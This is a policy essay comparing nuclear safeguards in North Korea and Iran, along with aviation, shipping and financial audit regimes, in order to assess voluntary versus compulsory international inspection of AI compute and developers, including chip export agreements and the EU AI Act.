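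In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The fuel oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December. Ten days later it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

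### Iran

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which inspectors had missed. The IAEA investigated, and in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it didn't (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), an article on these precedents for AI, describes the sanctions as the pressure that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

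Under that deal, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and much closer inspection. In January 2016 it began applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one after another, and inspectors reported each step. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out any of its nuclear commitments under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2022 it removed cameras the Agency had installed under the deal. Its ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors could still measure declared uranium, but they knew less and less about centrifuge production.

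UN Security Council Resolution 2231, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, also provided a framework for the deal. The Council ended its earlier sanctions and set the resolution to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Until then, any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could veto that vote and so help to restore the sanctions, although a veto usually shields a state from them.

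Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into effect in September. Iran, Russia and China say the step was illegal and that the whole UN regime expired in October. By either account, the 2015 framework was over. A chip deal could use the same method on a small scale, by letting an export licence lapse unless the body confirms the latest count. The seller could then stop deliveries without a new decision or a majority vote.

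Meanwhile the IAEA had been investigating traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. It concluded that three of the places had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that it couldn't tell where the material had gone. This was the basis for the non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment site, DW reports. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

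Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In September 2025 it agreed with the Agency on a procedure for resuming inspections. It cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution that November, which Davenport (2025) describes as the trigger in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Fighting stopped all inspections again in February 2026. The Agency was back at the undamaged Bushehr power plant by June, but it had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken chain of counts, seals and camera records that links an old measurement to the present. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

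On 9 September 2026 the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action in the Council, as Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Reporting Iran did not by itself bring new sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Council discussed the matter on 27 October. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

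Iran says it has committed no breach and that the attacks have made safe access impossible. The finding of June 2025 came before the attacks and concerned much older material, so the attacks can't explain it. They do help to explain the later loss of access, although the Agency's director general says no technical obstacle remains. Iran's mission in Vienna also complains that it has no assurance that information given to inspectors won't be used in future military operations, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. A government might have the same worry about AI safeguards, since a declaration of data centres and their power lines would also be a useful list of targets. The body could reduce the risk by keeping exact locations within the inspectorate and giving member states only totals.

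### What failed, detection or enforcement?

The two histories contain several failures with different causes.

| Event | What inspectors knew | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea understated its plutonium, 1992 | Samples contradicted the declaration | The Security Council urged cooperation; the United States negotiated a freeze |
| North Korea worked secretly on enrichment during the freeze | Little or nothing, because the work lay outside the monitored sites | The United States raised it after intelligence reports; fuel oil deliveries stopped |
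| North Korea ended the freeze, December 2002 | They watched it happen | The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the 2006 test |
| Iran built a secret enrichment plant, before 2002 | Nothing until an opposition group revealed it | Sanctions from 2006, then the 2015 deal |
| Iran exceeded the deal's limits, from 2019 | They measured and reported the excess | The United States had already left; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
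| Iran withheld its uranium stock from inspection, from June 2025 | They had an estimate of the earlier amount but did not know where all of it was | The Board reported Iran after 15 months; Russia and China opposed action |

Detection failed at undeclared sites but worked well at sites inspectors could enter, where governments caused the delays because they disagreed or had other priorities. The case of Iran's uranium since 2025 doesn't fit either description neatly. The Agency had already estimated the stock, but it lost track of the material when two states tried to solve the problem by attacking Iran and Iran shut inspectors out.

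### Do these failures discredit an "IAEA for AI"?

Critics can object that a body which only reports will not stop a determined cheat, and Wasil accepts much of this. The IAEA depends on powerful states for enforcement, and so does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the treaty banning those weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the treaty, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria.

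Reporting a breach may also damage detection, which strengthens the objection. Iran removed cameras in June 2022 as the Board prepared to censure it, and cancelled the inspection procedure after the resolution of November 2025. A party to safeguards on request can threaten to restrict inspections even more easily, since it never had to invite the inspectors. An inspectorate may therefore be tempted to report less in order to keep its access, but doing so would defeat the purpose of having access.

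Wasil replies that verification is valuable even when enforcement fails, because it gives governments facts they trust. Compliance will vary with politics, and agreements on AI need only last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. The North Korean freeze partly supports this view. For eight years nobody separated plutonium from the 8,000 rods. When the freeze ended, other governments learned of it within days and had almost four years before the first nuclear test. They might not have had that time without inspectors, though they used it badly.

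The reply is convincing for nuclear material but less so for AI, where there may be only weeks of warning. If the site with 100,000 chips finishes a forbidden run between two visits, the inspectors can tell other governments only that a new model may exist. Governments can still respond by strengthening their computer defences, and suppliers can hold back the next chips. But warning governments early enough to stop a run at a large site requires monitoring that works between visits.

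An interruption in inspections also does more damage in AI than in nuclear safeguards. If inspectors return to Iran and find all 440 kilograms of uranium, they will have recovered most of the knowledge they lost, because they can still weigh the material. But inspectors who return to a data centre after six months may never learn what its 100,000 chips computed in the meantime, even if they find every chip.

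The failures in North Korea and Iran are thus good evidence that inspectors cannot be relied on to prevent a breach. They are a weak argument against having inspectors, because without them governments would have faced the same vetoes and quarrels while knowing less about what was happening. An AI body can make it harder to leave quietly. The agreement could require it to publish, within a week of losing access, the date of the last full check, the number of chips then on site and how long a forbidden run would take on them. Other governments would then know how long they had to respond, even if the operator answered no further questions.

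## What changes when safeguards become compulsory

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged both North Korea and Iran to accept safeguards, and both shut inspectors out anyway. A legal duty does not guarantee access, but it means that a party that wants to avoid safeguards has to act first. Compulsory safeguards apply under a general rule to every deal, state or company of a certain kind, so a party can avoid them only by breaking the rule or giving up the benefits that come with it.

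A treaty binds only the states that join it, so states choose whether to accept even compulsory safeguards. Companies have less choice, because a parliament decides whether safeguards apply to them.

### Agreements, states and companies

If safeguards on state A's sale of 20,000 chips to state B were compulsory, a treaty would forbid its members to export such chips unless a body inspected them at the buyer's site. Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

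| An arrangement | At the request of A and B | Under a treaty on chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Both states | The treaty requires checks on every sale |
| Scope | What A and B agree on | All chips above the treaty's threshold |
| Refusal | The sale can go ahead without checks | B gets no chips |
| Publication | A and B choose the recipients | The treaty names the recipients |
| Sanction | A stops deliveries | All member exporters stop deliveries |
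| Exit | On the agreement's own terms | By leaving the treaty and losing supplies |

The sanction differs most. If A alone stops deliveries to B, B can look for another seller, but under a treaty that includes every exporter, there is no other seller.

For a state, the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself provides the comparison.

| A state | At its own request | Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without nuclear weapons |
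|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The state | The treaty obliges the state to negotiate with the IAEA |
| Scope | The facilities it lists | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Refusal | No breach | A breach that can reach the Security Council |
| Publication | As the agreement provides | The IAEA publishes general conclusions and protects details |
| Sanction | Loss of endorsement or supplies | Loss of IAEA help and rights; the Security Council may add more |
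| Exit | As agreed, sometimes only when the goods wear out | Three months' notice of leaving the treaty |

A compulsory scheme can be easier to leave than a requested one, as the last row shows. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement ends with its membership. India, which requested its safeguards, can't take a working reactor off its list that easily.

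For a company, the nearest real example is the European Union's AI Act, which binds developers that put general-purpose models on the European market.

| A company | At its own request | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The company | The European Commission |
| Scope | The sites and promises in the contract | The Act's duties for general-purpose models |
| Refusal | No breach, but no credit either | A fine |
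| Publication | As the contract provides | The Commission decides, and must protect trade secrets |
| Sanction | Loss of endorsement, or damages | A fine, or limits on the model's sale |
| Exit | After the notice period | By leaving the European market |

A company that asks for safeguards can negotiate the questions it will be asked. Under the Act, the Commission decides what to ask, though a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

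### Where refusing has a price

Many checks are legally voluntary, but a party can't get a licence, a shipment or a customer without them.

In August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign aviation authorities met international safety standards. No foreign government has to cooperate, but airlines from a country that falls short may not add flights to the United States. The pressure grew during the decade. FlightGlobal reports that 35 European countries started a common database of foreign aircraft and airlines that broke safety rules in 1998, and that a year later the FAA set safety criteria for foreign airlines that shared flight codes with American ones. Donors who buy only the medicines on WHO's list put similar pressure on drug makers.

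Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that states without a certified system for regulating advanced AI should be barred from importing large quantities of the best chips. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would remain effective because new generations of chips appear so quickly that nobody can usefully stockpile the old ones. A state that stopped cooperating would fall behind within a few years.

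How much refusing would hurt a party depends on how badly it needs what it would lose. An airline from a small country may depend on its route to New York. A state that can make its own chips, even worse ones, has more room to refuse, and the United States needs little if any permission from others to buy from Nvidia. Conditions of this kind would therefore constrain the Gulf states more than China or the United States, the two countries that lead in AI.

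Compulsory safeguards also change the applicant's motives. A company that asks for safeguards only to get an export licence will want the least demanding check that qualifies for it. The safeguards body, or the government that grants the licence, therefore has to set the standard before anyone applies, as WHO does.

### How aviation, shipping and finance made checks compulsory

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets aviation standards but relies on its member states to enforce them. In 1995 some members complained that ICAO couldn't check whether others were enforcing the standards. ICAO set up a voluntary assessment programme, funded by members' contributions. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts that its teams carried out 67 assessments in two years and confirmed that problems with safety oversight were worldwide. The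 heads of national aviation authorities discussed the results in November 1997 and recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* dates the ICAO Assembly's decision to adopt them to 1998, and the audits began in January 1999.

By October 1998, 85 of ICAO's 185 members, fewer than half, had requested an audit, and ICAO had completed 70, as Warwick reported in Flight International. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audits or related checks in 187 states, 97 per cent of its membership.

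ICAO made its audits compulsory because the voluntary ones had shown how common faults were, and because members wanted one set of criteria for everyone. The voluntary audits had not failed. Assad Kotaite, who presided over ICAO's Council, called them "very successful", and they had led to 30 follow-up visits at which officials reviewed plans to correct faults. The first three years of compulsory audits were to cost $5 million, or about $27,000 per state. ICAO's Council approved a standard memorandum that each state had to sign without changes. An AI body could use a similar memorandum to avoid negotiating access separately with every applicant.

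States agreed to audits sooner than they agreed to make the results public. In 1997 only the assessed state saw the results. From 1999 other members saw a summary, and ICAO later gave them the full report. But by early 2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), only 87 states had agreed to let ICAO post their results on a public website, and 17 of those had agreed only to excerpts from the newer audits.

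Shipping changed more slowly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, writes the rules, and the countries where owners register their ships, called flag states, must enforce them. Registers compete for owners' fees, so a state can gain from being lenient. IMO's *Historic background* traces the audit scheme to a request from the UN Commission on Sustainable Development for binding measures to make every flag state's ships meet the rules. Nineteen members proposed audits in June 2002, according to an IMO (2013) presentation.

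Voluntary audits ran from September 2006 to December 2015 and covered 67 member states, about 40 per cent. In 2009, IMO's governing bodies decided to make audits compulsory, citing the progress of the voluntary scheme. This required amendments to several treaties, which took effect on 1 January 2016. IMO (2026) reports that auditors have since examined 168 member states, or 94 per cent. They have averaged about 16 a year, up from seven under the voluntary scheme.

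After the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank created the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999 to examine countries' banks, markets and financial supervisors. The program was popular. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office counted 111 assessments, including updates, completed or under way by the end of the 2005 financial year. More importantly, the office found that after six years, 20 to 25 per cent of the countries with some importance for the world's financial system had not taken part, including the United States and China.

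In 2006 most of the IMF's directors, who represent its members, wanted to keep the assessments voluntary. After the American banking crisis spread around the world in 2008, the board made a stability assessment compulsory every five years for 25 countries and territories with large, interconnected financial sectors. It did so in September 2010, when more than three-quarters of all members had already volunteered (IMF 2010), so the aim was to have particular members assessed rather than to raise the total. The list had grown to 47 by 2021, with some members due only every ten years, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. Members not on the list can still volunteer.

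The United States and China had both agreed to an assessment before the rule made it compulsory. They did so after the G20, a group of large economies, pledged in November 2008 that its members would undergo one. China's began in 2009, and the IMF published the American one in July 2010. The rule then required both countries to repeat the assessment every five years.

An assessment can miss the danger even when a country takes part. Ireland volunteered to have its financial system assessed, and an update in 2006 was favourable. Two years later the government had to guarantee the debts of its largest banks.

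For AI, the method used in these cases is more encouraging than the speed. During the voluntary years, the organisations trained auditors, tested the questions and produced evidence that persuaded governments to go further. But the change to a compulsory system took about four years in aviation, 11 in finance and almost 14 in shipping, counting from the first complaint or proposal, or from the programme's launch. All three organisations also had nearly universal membership when they started, whereas an AI body would have to recruit its members first.

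### From listed reactors to whole countries

Making the same change to nuclear safeguards took a new treaty. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A reactor came under safeguards because a supplier insisted or a state asked, and the safeguards did not extend to the rest of the country's nuclear activities. China's first nuclear test in 1964 strengthened fears that many more states would build the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards.

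The duty to accept safeguards still takes effect through a separate agreement with each state. The treaty gives a new member 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring one into force, but North Korea joined in December 1985 and its agreement took effect only in 1992. By the mid-2020s about 180 states had comprehensive agreements. The rules themselves leave a gap, because a state may withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel.

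Comprehensive safeguards also gave the Agency broader rights than it could use. Until 1991 inspectors mainly checked the material that states declared. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, governments expected the Agency to look for hidden facilities as well. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it had previously lacked the political support and money to do so. Under a comprehensive agreement the Agency can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needs the state's permission to enter. If the state refuses, the Agency can only take the matter to the Security Council. The office considered states' limited willingness to give up sovereignty the most fundamental limit on detection.

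The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards in the states that gave up nuclear weapons and exempts the five that kept them. The IMF did the opposite in 2010, when it made financial stability assessments compulsory for the countries whose financial crises would do the most damage elsewhere. A compulsory system for AI would have to follow one of these approaches. If it followed the treaty's, inspectors could enter data centres in Brazil or Kenya but not the American and Chinese ones where companies train the most capable models. The IMF's approach fits the danger better, but it would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which are the hardest to persuade.

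### Who volunteers, and do they behave better?

Critics of voluntary schemes suspect that the worst performers stay away, or that they join for the reputation and carry on as before. The chemical industry provides good evidence on both points. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public, but in the early years nobody from outside checked whether they did.

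Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members over about a decade. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members did not improve faster than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants of participating companies emitted about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of other companies.

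The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from a second study by the same two economists, covering 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005. It found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent, or three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Both studies corrected for the fact that members had chosen to join by using the characteristics of other companies in the same industry, and the results depend on how well that correction works. If both are right, the programme reduced explosions and leaks, which are costly to the company and embarrass the whole industry, but not routine emissions that few people notice.

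Sanctions seem to affect which companies join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that a forestry programme that expelled members for breaking its rules attracted cleaner companies than programmes without such a threat.

AI companies have a mixed record on promises that nobody enforces. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used only public evidence to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was little more than half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, so a low score doesn't prove that its security is weak. Outsiders can't tell whether such a company lacks security or just hasn't disclosed it, but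 an inspector could.

Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to the IAEA model, and describes the leading developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six. He warns that the ratings are one person's judgement. His six cases also can't separate the effect of a weak design from the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems.

Evidence from voluntary assessments by outsiders is more favourable. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office studied 25 countries in depth and found that 11 had begun to publish financial stability reports, or to include stress tests in them, after an assessment, though it cautioned that this did not prove the assessment was the cause. When the office surveyed the authorities about their motives, 80 per cent said they had wanted an independent view of their financial sector, and only 18 per cent mentioned sending a signal to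 markets. Of the IMF and World Bank staff who led the assessment teams, 40 per cent said that sending a signal to markets was one of the authorities' motives.

Neither Responsible Care nor the White House promises sent in inspectors with an agreed right of access, so they are good evidence against promises without checks but weak evidence against safeguards on request. The early financial assessments are a closer parallel. Countries that volunteered for them often seem to have benefited, but some of the countries it was most important to examine did not volunteer.

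### Compulsory oversight of AI companies today

The EU AI Act contains the strongest compulsory powers over AI developers now in force. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

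The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or breaks its duties faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

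These powers cover general-purpose models. The articles that grant them do not provide for inspectors to count chips in a Texan data centre, and the Commission could hardly send inspectors there without American consent. The Commission has influence over American developers because they want to sell in Europe.

In the United States, Illinois has an audit law for AI, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Audit laws can make a check compulsory while leaving the work to private firms, much as company law does for accounts. The quality of the audit still depends on who chooses the auditor and who can discipline it, as it does in a voluntary audit.

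None of these laws gives an international body a right of entry. A legislature normally gives powers to its own authorities, or to auditors who answer to them. The Commission could appoint experts who also worked for an international body, but they would be acting for the Commission, and their access would end with its investigation. The US Constitution also forbids states, including Illinois and California, to make treaties. They could require a developer to hire an auditor that an international body had accredited, but they could not themselves give the body's staff visas or immunity.

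The Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW inspectors the right to visit private chemical plants without an invitation from the owners. The United States passed a law in 1998 to let them in, with a procedure for obtaining a warrant if an owner objects. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. So compulsory international inspection of companies requires both a treaty and a national law, and a government can weaken the treaty when it writes the law.

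### A regulator, an export agreement or voluntary checks?

Kirchschlaeger wants a regulator with the power to approve, inspect and punish. His reasons are apparent in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, which asks whether existing AI initiatives require technology companies to change anything, whether they can stop a practice that violates human rights, and whether anyone can hold a state or company to account. Safeguards on request would do poorly on all three, since a company that violates human rights is unlikely to ask for an inspection. But states would have to give his agency more power than the IAEA has ever had, including control over research. Even if he is right about what is needed, every major government might refuse to join.

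Belfield divides the work between two institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to states that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. The division follows nuclear history, in which the IAEA came first and the Non-Proliferation Treaty reinforced it about a decade later. It also separates inspection from punishment, because the inspectors would only certify compliance and the exporting states would withhold the chips.

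He expects both to grow in stages. National institutes would test models together, governments would turn the results into common standards, and the agency would begin with light monitoring, such as checking whether companies had published what they promised. Inspections of the largest data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring features. For the chips, he proposes a registry first, then random audits along the supply chain, then security features in the chips. Export restrictions tied to the agency's findings would follow.

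The plan needs few founders because, by Belfield's count, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the advanced chip supply chain. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, that buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a new division between haves and have-nots, and that China would probably see it as hostile. He answers that American export controls already create all three problems, while his agreement would at least offer a way to earn access. This argument is persuasive for the Gulf states but less so for China, since he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China.

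A larger difficulty is that the members would be judging themselves. If inspectors found an American company in breach, the other members would have to persuade the United States to cut off supplies to its own industry. The agreement could regulate chip buyers fairly well but would have much less power over the country with the largest developers. Belfield's plan also depends on advanced models continuing to need more computing power. If developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer or scattered chips, an export rule would lose much of its purpose.

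*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) goes further and proposes building the limit into the hardware. Its "pause button" combines export controls and production caps with chips that stop at a fixed amount of computing or when they lack a valid licence. Such chips would make some checks on training runs unnecessary, but inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had altered the chips. The paper does not claim that the technology or the political will exists yet.

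The argument for keeping checks voluntary is that officials cooperate more with checks they have asked for. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF's directors argued in 2006 that assessments had built the most capacity where national authorities regarded them as their own. An official who has asked for an inspection may show inspectors problems that an official under orders might not mention, because the rules don't require it. In aviation, Kotaite favoured help over punishment, saying "I do not like sanctions" because a boycott would not make a country's airspace any safer.

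That argument applies to a regulator that lacks money or trained staff, which was the usual problem ICAO found, but not to a developer that understands its own work and wants to hide it. The IMF had both kinds of members, and after 2008 it made checks compulsory for those that could do the most harm to others and voluntary for the rest. For AI, this division is more promising than making checks compulsory for everyone or for no one. It would put the duty on perhaps a dozen developers and their host states. No treaty imposes that duty yet. In the meantime, safeguards on request could test the methods, and chip exporters could start to reward those who accept them.

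### What a request adds when inspection is compulsory

Requests would still be useful if inspection became compulsory, because a general rule sets a minimum and some parties need more. ICAO still offered audits on request, at the state's own cost, after its audits became compulsory in 1999. A state that had corrected its faults could ask for one instead of waiting years for its next compulsory audit. The IMF likewise lets members on its compulsory list ask for assessments more often. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have taken part regularly even though they were not on the list of 29 members that applied from 2013.

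States or companies can also request safeguards on a promise that goes beyond the law. The EU AI Act doesn't forbid a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so if states A and B agree on that limit for site Y, the Commission has no reason to check whether they keep to it. One authority's finding may also fail to convince people elsewhere, so a developer that had satisfied the Commission might still want an international body to confirm a claim for customers in India or officials in Beijing.

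In the nuclear system, voluntary steps have also raised the compulsory standard. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the Additional Protocol, but most states have accepted it, which has made refusal look suspicious. An AI body could introduce stricter methods in the same way, first for parties that ask for them and later for everyone.

Older safeguards agreements can also serve as a fallback. When a comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreement takes effect, it suspends the IAEA's other safeguards in that state rather than ending them. If the state later leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, item-specific safeguards on a reactor it imported can resume. Similarly, a chip deal's safeguards agreement could be suspended while the buyer belonged to a wider AI treaty and resume if the buyer left.

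Requested inspections would compete with compulsory ones for the same staff. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office saw a growing tension between accepting volunteers and giving priority to the countries that mattered most. The body could limit the problem by doing compulsory inspections first and charging the full cost of requested ones. It should also not let a requested inspection replace a compulsory one. Otherwise a developer that expected a hard inspection in June could request an easy one in May and argue that it had already been inspected.
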